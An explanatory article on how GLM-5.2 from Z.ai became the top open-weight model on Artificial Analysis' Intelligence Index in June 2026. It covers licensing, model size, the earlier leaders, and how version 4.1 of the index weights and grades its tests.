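# GLM-5.2's lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

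## Artificial Analysis, Z.ai and open-weight models

On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, published *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, which gave GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a score of 51 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. GLM-5.2 became the highest-scoring open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, ahead of three other Chinese models, MiniMax-M3 (44), DeepSeek V4 Pro (44) and Kimi K2.6 (43). According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, only two models then available scored higher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55), both American and proprietary.

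### Open-weight, open-source and proprietary models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to continue a text. The expensive part is training, which sets the numbers. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models. Customers can use Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 only through the maker's service or a licensed partner, at the maker's price and for as long as the maker offers the model. Access can also end suddenly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the US government barred non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company temporarily stopped offering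 Fable 5. The ranking above therefore excludes Fable 5.

Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.2, because other people hold copies. They can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, or sell access to it. The day after the weights came out, the software developer Simon Willison counted nine providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access (*GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). Almost all charged the same price as Z.ai.

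Open weights do not make a model fully open-source. Outsiders can rebuild ordinary software from its source code, but to rebuild a language model they would need its training data and training code. Z.ai has not disclosed the data or the methods specific to GLM-5.2, so outsiders can study how the finished model behaves but cannot reproduce it or search its training data for test questions. Many people, including Z.ai, still use "open-source" loosely. Artificial Analysis rates models' openness on a separate Openness Index, which runs from 0 to 18 and covers pre-training data, post-training data, methodology, training code and licensing. In January 2026, OLMo 2, from the American research institute AI2, led that index, according to the podcast Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

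Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the files. A company can therefore build a commercial product on GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai or asking its permission. Anyone who passes on copies must include the copyright notice and license text, and Z.ai accepts no liability if something goes wrong. Not every open-weight model has such terms. Willison, in *6 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*, described the custom MIT license of Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as "not quite open source".

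### Total and active parameters

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has roughly 750 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them at any one step. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 75 of the model's 78 layers each contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, plus one shared block. For each fragment of text, a small component in the layer scores the 256 experts and sends the fragment through the eight with the highest scores. Every fragment also goes through the shared block.

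All the parameters have to be in memory because the next fragment may need a different eight experts, so the total number of parameters determines how much hardware the model needs. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each fragment takes. Since only about 5% of the parameters are active, that amount is closer to what a 40-billion-parameter model needs than to what a conventional 750-billion-parameter model needs.

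Sources disagree on GLM-5.2's total parameter count. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives 744 billion, while Willison and The Batch give 753 billion. The larger number comes from counting the parameters in the published files, which SemiAnalysis puts at 753,329,940,480. The smaller number goes back to GLM-5, the February 2026 model on which GLM-5.2 builds. GLM-5's files also contain more parameters than the official 744 billion, at 753.9 billion.

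The official figure appears to leave out one layer of the model, although the GLM-5 Team writes in its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), that it counted that layer. The extra layer guesses several text fragments ahead to speed up generation. By the dimensions in a table in the report, it holds about 9.95 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its experts. Subtracting it from 753.9 billion leaves 743.9 billion. According to a note to the table, the count also excludes the word embeddings and the output layer, which translate between text fragments and the numbers inside the model. Each has 154,880 rows of 6,144 numbers, so together they would explain only 1.9 billion of the gap of almost ten billion.

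GLM-5.2 is too big to run on a personal computer. Willison gives the download size as 1.51 terabytes, about two bytes per parameter. Z.ai also publishes a version about half that size, which stores the parameters less precisely. The vLLM project, which makes open-source software for running language models, lists a minimum of 893 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smaller version and suggests a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Anyone may download GLM-5.2, but in practice companies, universities and hosting services run it, and most other users rent access from them.

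### Tokens, context windows and reasoning effort

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and its own earlier work. GLM-5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, against 200,000 for its predecessor GLM-5.1, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer. The window matters most for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, such as a command line, and the record of those steps keeps growing. A large window does not guarantee that the model uses everything in it well. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source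 leaders in coding marathons* quotes Z.ai as calling a window of this size "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable". GLM-5.2 handles text only. Z.ai has a separate family of models that accept images, but the latest, GLM-5V-Turbo, is not open-weight.

Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users pay for the reasoning tokens as well as the answer. On an average task in the index, GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 output tokens, of which 37,000 were reasoning. Makers therefore let users choose a level of reasoning effort. GLM-5.2 has two levels, high and max, and users can also switch the reasoning off. OpenAI calls one of its settings xhigh. More effort usually produces better answers, but it takes longer and costs more.

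A model can appear several times on a leaderboard because its score and cost vary with its reasoning setting. The weights are the same in each entry. A label such as "DeepSeek V4 Pro (max)" identifies both the model and the setting. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at max, which is the default setting and the one Z.ai recommends for reproducing its benchmark results. That score may not apply when the model runs at high or with reasoning off.

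### Z.ai

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University. The company and the university are still linked, and both are named on the technical report on GLM-5. Z.ai is publicly traded, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company centered on foundation models for artificial general intelligence. The city government is promoting a local company, and its description is narrow enough to exclude most possible rivals.

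The company gives away its main text models and earns money from services around them. Developers can pay Z.ai by the token, or subscribe to a coding plan for $12.60 to $112 a month. The GLM-5 Team reports adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend.

GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's third flagship release of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5 came out on 11 February and GLM-5.1 on 7 April. Paying subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Z.ai published the weights on the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and ModelScope on 16 June. Artificial Analysis published the model's score the same day. By then, at least eight other companies, including DeepInfra, Fireworks and Baseten, were offering the model on their own servers.

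### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tests AI models and the services that run them, and publishes the results on a free website. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers and needed to know which model was good enough, fast enough and cheap enough for each step. He told Latent Space that nobody was publishing independent measurements of all three. The site opened in January 2024. By January 2026 the firm had just over 20 employees, and it is now headquartered in San Francisco.

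Artificial Analysis sells large companies subscriptions to reports that help them choose AI technology, and it runs private tests for paying clients, including AI developers. A company whose model appears in the public ranking may therefore also be a customer. The founders say that nobody pays to be on the website and that nobody can pay for a better result. Developers sometimes give the firm private access to a model before release, and they could supply a stronger model for those tests than the one they later sell. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis repeats the tests through accounts that the developer cannot connect to it, a practice it calls its mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith says that no developer has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat either. These are the founders' own descriptions of their safeguards, given in an interview with Shawn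 Wang, whom Artificial Analysis lists among its investors.

Several of the other investors also have interests in the industry. The recruitment site Standout links Nat Friedman to Meta, Adam D'Angelo to OpenAI, Daniel Gross to the AI company SSI, and Clem Delangue to Hugging Face, which distributes GLM-5.2. Standout puts the total raised at $3.5 million. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, which publishes The Batch, is also an investor. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the newsletter's article on an earlier version of the index, disclosed his investment. These ties mean that praise for the index from The Batch or Latent Space is not fully independent, though none of this is evidence that anyone has influenced a score.

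The index became popular because developers' own figures are hard to compare, since each developer chooses its own tests, prompts and settings. Hill-Smith cites Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which Google used a special prompting method to report a score above GPT-4's on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests in the same way on every model and combines the results into one number, which buyers can use to narrow down hundreds of models and reporters can put in a headline. Willison calls the index one of the most widely respected independent benchmarks. Developers cite it too. *GLM-5*, for example, reports a score of 50 in its introduction.

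That 50 came from version 4.0 of the index, though, and GLM-5.2's 51 comes from version 4.1, which uses a different set of tests, so the one-point difference doesn't measure Z.ai's progress over those four months. GLM-5.1, the more recent of the two older models, scored only 40 on version 4.1.

Within one version of the index, small differences in score mean little because models' answers vary from run to run. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until the margin of error is "plus or minus one" at 95% confidence, Hill-Smith told Latent Space. GLM-5.2's seven-point lead over the next open-weight models is far too large to be noise, but the one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be. The margin covers only random variation, not the possibility that developers improve at the tests faster than at the work the tests are meant to represent. Hill-Smith called this the biggest problem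 with benchmarks of this kind and saw no remedy except to keep building new tests.

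## The open-weight leaders from January to early June 2026

Between January and mid-June 2026, six models in turn held the highest open-weight score on the index, and a seventh tied for it. Artificial Analysis scored all seven on version 4.0, which it introduced in January and replaced on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2's weights came out.

### Version 4.0 and its ten tests

On version 3 of the index, the best model had reached 73 points, and some of the tests behind that score had become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 90.1% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, both Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored above 96%. When all the leading models do this well, a test adds about the same number of points to each, which raises their index scores but doesn't help readers choose between them. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps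 Intelligence Index*, one reason for such high scores may be contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the models' training data.

Version 4.0 dropped these two tests and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and added three on which even the best models did poorly. The top score fell to about 50, although the models had not changed. VentureBeat reported at the launch that top models scored "50 or below", while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* puts GPT-5.2 at 51. Artificial Analysis revised the ratings from one of the new tests while version 4.0 was in use, which may explain the difference.

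That test, GDPval-AA, measures office work using tasks from 44 occupations. The model gets a command line and web access and has to produce a finished file, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Another language model compares the files from two competitors without knowing which is whose, and Artificial Analysis converts the wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings. A model's rating can change after its release. Kimi K2.6's fell from 1520 on 20 April to 1484 four days later. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating in the index when it first evaluates the model.

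AA-Omniscience, the second new test, has 6,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. Accuracy makes up 6.25% of the index, and a measure that depends on the hallucination rate makes up another 6.25%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy at launch, 54%, but gave a wrong answer to 88% of the remaining questions.

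CritPt, the third, consists of 71 unpublished physics problems written by more than 50 researchers. VentureBeat compares them to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. GPT-5.2 scored highest at launch, with 11.5%.

Seven tests carried over from version 3. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model being tested handles 114 technical support cases while another model plays the customer. It succeeds only if the problem is fixed, for example if the customer's mobile data works again. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 command-line tasks, including modernizing a COBOL program and installing Windows XP. SciCode tests programming for scientific research, AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents, and IFBench tests how exactly a model follows instructions. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many disciplines, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions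 in biology, physics and chemistry. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts the ten tests into agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general, and each category counted for a quarter of the total.

### Five changes of leader

The table shows each leader's score on version 4.0. The two distances are those on the day the model took the lead.

| Leader | Took the lead | Score | Ahead of next open-weight model | Behind best proprietary model | Led for |
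|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | January, at launch of version 4.0 | 42 | less than 1 | 9 (GPT-5.2) | under 4 weeks |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January | 47 | 5 | 4 (GPT-5.2) | 15 days |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 11 February | 50 | 3 | 3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 55 days |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April | 51 | 1 | 6 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April | 54 | 3 | 3 (three models tied) | 53 days, partly shared |
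| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 12 June | 55 | 1 | almost 10 (Claude Fable 5) | 4 days |

GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, was already the best open-weight model when version 4.0 of the index appeared. Its lead was very small, since DeepSeek V3.2 also had a rounded score of 42, as Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) shows. Kimi K2.5 then took the lead by five points, the largest margin on version 4.0. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it was also the first leading open-weight model to accept images as input.

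Two weeks later GLM-5 became the first open-weight model to reach 50 on this version. It had 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-4.7, and scored eight points higher. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's, because it declined to answer more often. Hallucination rate has a weight of 6.25% in the index, so the drop accounted for 3.5 of the eight points.

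GLM-5 led for almost eight weeks, although MiniMax-M2.7, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, matched its score of 50. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro scored 49 in March, but Xiaomi had not released the model's weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026).

Z.ai then overtook its own GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, which it had built to work on a single task for up to eight hours, checking its results and changing its approach as it went. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article in The Batch, gives the new model's index score as 51, only one point more than GLM-5, although its GDPval-AA rating was about 130 points higher. Terminal-Bench Hard, a test in version 4.0 of the index, stopped a model after 100 rounds of planning and acting, so that version may have been poorly suited to measuring such long work. However, Artificial Analysis says the limit mostly cut off models stuck in a loop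 and made no consistent difference to performance.

On 20 April, Moonshot regained the lead with Kimi K2.6. It scored 54, while the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored 57, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports. Two more Chinese models followed that week. One was Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* dates to 22 April. It also scored 54, but Xiaomi had still not published the weights on 24 April. By 30 April it had, and MiMo V2.5 Pro shared the lead with Kimi K2.6.

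DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April and scored 52, so it never led. It did better than Kimi K2.6 on five of the ten tests, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, also in The Batch. On AA-Omniscience, however, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives V4 Pro a hallucination rate of 94%, against 39% for Kimi K2.6. This difference lowered its score by about 3.4 points. V4 Pro would have taken first place if it had declined to answer as readily as Kimi K2.6 without losing any correct answers.

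MiniMax began selling access to MiniMax-M3 on 1 June, and a week later Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) gave the model 55 on the index, noting that it would become the open-weight leader once its weights were available. The weights came out on 12 June, according to Modular's *Day Zero* (2026), an announcement by one of the companies hosting the model. M3 is fairly small for a leader, with about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It attempted only 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions and answered just 15% of them correctly, but its hallucination rate was 16%. The two measures had equal weight, so the low hallucination rate made up for much of the low accuracy.

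M3's lead ended four days later, when Artificial Analysis released version 4.1, rescored the older models on it and put GLM-5.2 first.

### How unusual a seven-point lead was

GLM-5.2's seven-point lead over the next open-weight models was larger than any lead on version 4.0. The closest was Kimi K2.5's lead of five points. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 led by three points each, and GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M3 led by one point each, which is within the index's margin of error.

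Larger leads had occurred on version 3 of the index. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67, six points ahead of MiniMax-M2 (61), which was four ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (57), according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025).

However, seven points on version 4.1 may not represent the same difference in ability as seven points on an earlier version. GPT-5.5 was six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on version 4.0 and twelve ahead on version 4.1, although neither model had changed, while the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 was three points on both. GLM-5.2 has no score on version 4.0, so its lead cannot be measured on the older scale. Its lead was the largest in points, but it is uncertain how much larger it was than Kimi K2.5's or Kimi K2 Thinking's.

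The earlier leads also don't suggest that a large lead lasts. Kimi K2.5 had the largest lead on version 4.0 but lost it after 15 days, while GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 had smaller leads that lasted more than seven weeks. How long a model led depended mostly on when another company released a better one.

### The distance to the proprietary models

Open-weight models had moved much closer to proprietary models over the previous year. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives DeepSeek V3 0324, the best open-weight model of spring 2025, a score of 22, about 13 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that in February 2026, GLM-5 was three points behind Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53.

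The gap then widened. By the time GLM-5.1 came out in April, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 57. Kimi K2.6 narrowed the gap to three points, but three days later, on 23 April, Artificial Analysis named GPT-5.5 the new leading model, and its score of 60 doubled the gap to six. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the ranking dated 31 May, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61, seven points ahead of Kimi K2.6. In June, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model, which means it scored almost 65.

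Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in April, scored 54. That was one point more than the best proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6, had about ten weeks earlier, when GLM-5 came out.

Open-weight models were further behind on the hardest tests than their total scores showed. At the end of April, the three best open-weight models scored between 43% and 46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, where GPT-5.5 scored 61%. On CritPt they scored between 4% and 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam they were 8 to 10 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. Open-weight models had caught up on easier tests. GLM-5 solved 98% of the cases in τ²-Bench Telecom, so that test could no longer separate the leaders and was replaced in version 4.1.

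### Why all the leaders were Chinese

Every model in the table came from a Chinese company, as did the ten highest-scoring open-weight models at the end of April. The best two non-Chinese models then were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Artificial Analysis (2025) traces the Chinese lead in open models to DeepSeek's releases in late 2024, which Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax followed with their own.

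The main reason is that several Chinese companies released the weights of their strongest models, while American companies released the weights of much smaller ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher-scoring models throughout this period but did not release their weights. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro each have about a trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The open-weight ranking is therefore not evidence that Chinese companies were better at building models.

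Unlike most American companies, Nvidia published larger models, but these also scored lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer edition of the command-line test, SemiAnalysis lists Nemotron 3 Ultra at 56.4% and MiniMax-M3 at 66.0%. Each company ran the test on its own model, so the comparison is approximate.

Chinese companies also kept some models closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 57 at the end of May, three points more than the open-weight leaders, but Alibaba did not release its weights. MiniMax released M3's weights, but companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need MiniMax's written permission to use the model commercially. Z.ai's MIT license for GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 has no such condition.

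## What version 4.1 of the index measures and how it is calculated

Version 4.1 of the index combines the results of nine tests into one number between 0 and 100. Artificial Analysis scores a model from 0 to 100 on each of ten components, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and adds the results to get the index score. Half of the weight is on three agentic tests, in which the model does office work, solves problems on a command line or serves a bank's customers. The other half is on six tests of questions and programming problems.

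The index has ten components from nine tests because AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, supplies two. One measures how many questions a model answers correctly, and the other measures how well it avoids giving wrong answers. The table lists the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June. The last column shows how many points a model must gain on a component to raise its index score by one point.

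| Component | Weight | Tasks | Grading | Test set | Gain worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 220 | AI judges compare two models' files | public | 5 (100 Elo points) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 | automatic tests | public | 6.3 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 14% | 97 | check of the bank's database | public | 7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 | AI model compares answer with key | public | 8.3 |
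| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 6,000 | AI model compares answer with key | 600 questions public | 12.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | same 6,000 | same | same | 25 |
| SciCode | 8% | 288 | automatic tests | public | 12.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 198 | match with the correct letter | public | 16.7 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 100 | AI model compares answer with key | public | 16.7 |
| CritPt | 6% | 70 | benchmark's own grading server | solutions private | 16.7 |

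AA-Omniscience and CritPt, the two tests with private material, make up 18% of the index. Developers can download the rest, so that material could end up in a model's training data. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share to 40% to make the tests harder to game.

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples, and lets reasoning models write as much as their makers allow. On most tests, the score is the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. The firm runs Terminal-Bench three times, and τ³-Bench and CritPt five times each, then averages the results to reduce the effect of luck.

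### GDPval-AA v2, step by step

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight. Its score takes several steps to calculate because it comes from comparisons between models rather than a count of correct answers.

The tasks come from OpenAI. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, and OpenAI published five per occupation, for a total of 220 in the test. In one task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as a touring band's sound technician. It has to draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF, showing the positions of five musicians and their amplifiers, microphones and monitors, and add numbered lists of all inputs and outputs.

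The model works on an isolated Linux computer with the task's reference files. Stirrup, an open-source program from Artificial Analysis, lets it run commands, search the web and read web pages. Models that can process images also get a tool for viewing image files. GLM-5.2 cannot use this tool, so it has to lay out a slide deck or a stage plan without seeing the result.

A model has up to 250 turns, compared with 100 in version 4.0. A turn is one message and its tool calls. If the record of the work fills more than 70% of the context window, Stirrup prompts the model for a summary and deletes the earlier turns. GLM-5.2, which has a 1-million-token window, reaches that point at 700,000 tokens, while GLM-5.1 reached it at 140,000. The model finishes by submitting its files, or it can give up early.

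A language model then judges the files against another model's files for the same task. It receives the reference files and both submissions, labeled A and B at random. In version 4.0, a single Gemini model from Google judged every pair. Version 4.1 splits the pairs among three leading models, so each pair still has only one judge.

Artificial Analysis first pairs a new model with a wide range of others to get a rough rating. Later it mostly picks opponents with similar ratings, because a close match provides more information than one with an obvious winner.

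The comparisons produce Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two models has a meaning. By the usual Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)),

so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. To fix the scale, Artificial Analysis set the work of human experts at 1000. The older GDPval-AA scale has a different reference point, and ratings on the two scales are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 has 1890 on the old scale and 1638 on the new one.

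The index needs a score from 0 to 100, so Artificial Analysis converts the rating. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article from July 2026, gives the formula as

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000).

"Clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Multiplied by 100, the formula gives 0 for a rating of 500, 25 for the human baseline of 1000, and 100 for a rating of 2500. The firm's own methodology page gives the same formula for AA-Briefcase, a similar test that the firm added to the index in September.

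Claude Opus 4.8's rating of 1638 becomes a score of 56.9, which adds 11.4 points to its index score. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 becomes 51.6 and adds 10.3. This 1.1-point difference is about as large as their gap on the whole index, where they scored 56 and 55, so the two models were practically equal on the other nine components combined.

As in version 4.0, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. Without this rule, Claude Fable 5 would have lost 0.6 index points in a few weeks, because its rating fell from 1818 at the launch of version 4.1 to about 1756 in July. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes a drawback of the rule for version 5: a total recalculated from the ratings currently on the website may differ slightly from the official one.

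### The two other agentic tests

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the model a command line and a goal in an area such as software engineering, system administration, data processing or security. Automatic tests check the result, and the model gets credit for a task only if all of them pass.

Terminal-Bench Hard, the edition in version 4.0, stopped a model after 100 rounds or once it had read 1 million tokens in total. A model rereads its record in every round, so the total grows quickly. A model that averaged 10,000 tokens per round would reach both limits at the same time. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has no token limit and allows 250 rounds and at least two hours per task. These limits suit models like GLM-5.2, which Z.ai built for long tasks.

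In τ³-Bench Banking, the model acts as a customer support agent at a bank, and another model plays the customer. The bank has about 700 policy documents, totaling roughly 195,000 tokens. The model has to search them by keyword, find the rule that applies and make the right changes to the account in several steps. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents.

The score depends only on what the bank's database contains at the end, for example whether the model has opened a dispute or issued a provisional credit. In version 4.1, the grading was wrong in some cases where a model had run into a problem and recovered. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected this in a later release, which Artificial Analysis adopted in August.

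### Questions and programming problems

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The index uses the 2,158 that do not include an image, so text-only models are tested on the same questions as the others. Many answers are short phrases or formulas that can be written in several ways, so a language model checks each answer against the key. Version 4.1 used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for this.

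AA-Omniscience asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its accuracy is 40%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to 30 of the 60 questions it did not get right. Its non-hallucination score is 100 minus this rate, which is also 50. Accuracy has a weight of 8% in the index and non-hallucination has a weight of 4%, so they add 3.2 and 2 points to the model's index score, or 5.2 in total.

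If the model had guessed on the 30 questions it declined and got three right, its accuracy would have risen to 43%, but its hallucination rate would have risen to 100% and the total would have fallen to 3.4 points. Guessing therefore lowers the total unless the guesses are often right.

SciCode has 288 programming problems from 16 scientific disciplines. The model gets background information written by scientists and has to write the next part of a Python program. Automatic tests then run the code. In version 4.1, the tests stopped after 60 seconds, so some correct but slow programs counted as failures. Artificial Analysis extended the limit to 300 seconds in September.

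GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, each chosen because both experts who tried it answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average, worth 1.5 index points. The leading models did so well that Artificial Analysis dropped the test in September.

AA-LCR measures how well a model reasons over long documents. For each of the 100 questions, the model receives about 100,000 tokens of material, such as company reports, legal texts or government consultations, and has to combine information from several documents. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in September, it corrected 16 of the 100 answers in the answer key. If correct answers to all 16 questions had previously been marked wrong, a perfect model would have lost about one index point.

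CritPt uses 70 research-level physics problems. The answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, and a dedicated server checks them. The solutions are private, so a developer cannot train a model on them, even by accident.

The choice of grading model had a small effect on the index. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with a newer model, and also updated τ³-Bench. Most models' index scores changed by less than one point. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. A change of that size can move a model several places where scores are close.

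### Why the old scores fell

Version 4.1 replaced three of version 4.0's tests (GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom) with harder editions. It also dropped IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, because the leading models all did well on it. The other six tests stayed.

The weights of the four categories also changed. The agents category, which consists of GDPval-AA and τ³-Bench, rose from 25% to 34%. Coding and scientific reasoning each fell to 24%, and the general category fell to 18%. Terminal-Bench belongs to coding, although it is also an agentic test.

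Artificial Analysis recalculated the scores of existing models, and all those in the table fell. The older scores come from earlier announcements and two copies of the ranking, one by lmlearning.cn and one in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which dates from 7 June.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | almost 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
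| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 55 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 40 | −11 |

The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI lost about five points under version 4.1, while most open-weight models lost eleven or twelve. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is proprietary, lost as much as the open-weight models, so the new version did not penalize models simply for being open-weight. Its new agentic tests and weighting favored the Anthropic and OpenAI models over both Google's model and the Chinese ones.

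DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only eight points and overtook Kimi K2.6, partly because the weight on hallucination fell from 6.25% to 4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's much higher hallucination rate lowered its score relative to Kimi K2.6 by 3.4 points under the old weight and by 2.2 under the new one. This 1.2-point change explains a little under half of the shift between the two models, and the rest came from the new tests and the other weights.

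The new weights also hurt MiniMax-M3, because its low hallucination rate had made up for its low accuracy. AA-Omniscience contributed 6.2 points to its score on version 4.0 and 4.6 on version 4.1.

Half of a version 4.1 score comes from tests that were not in version 4.0, so GLM-5's 50 on version 4.0 and GLM-5.2's 51 on version 4.1 are not comparable. If GLM-5 had lost as many points between versions as GLM-5.1 did, it would have scored about 39 on version 4.1, twelve points less than GLM-5.2.

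For comparisons over longer periods, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. This method can place models on the same scale even if they were released years apart and evaluated on different tests.

### What the index leaves out

The index tests models in English and almost entirely with text. Being able to view images can help in GDPval-AA, but no component measures it directly, so GLM-5.2 loses little by lacking that ability. Artificial Analysis has separate tests for images and speech, and a Multilingual Index that covers 16 languages, but none of these results count toward the main index.

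No component measures safety either. A model's score does not rise if it refuses to help with a cyberattack, or fall if users can easily talk it out of its restrictions. The hallucination component comes closest, but it measures only whether a model admits that it does not know a fact.

Price and speed do not affect the score. With version 4.1, Artificial Analysis began publishing the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task, which buyers can compare with the score.

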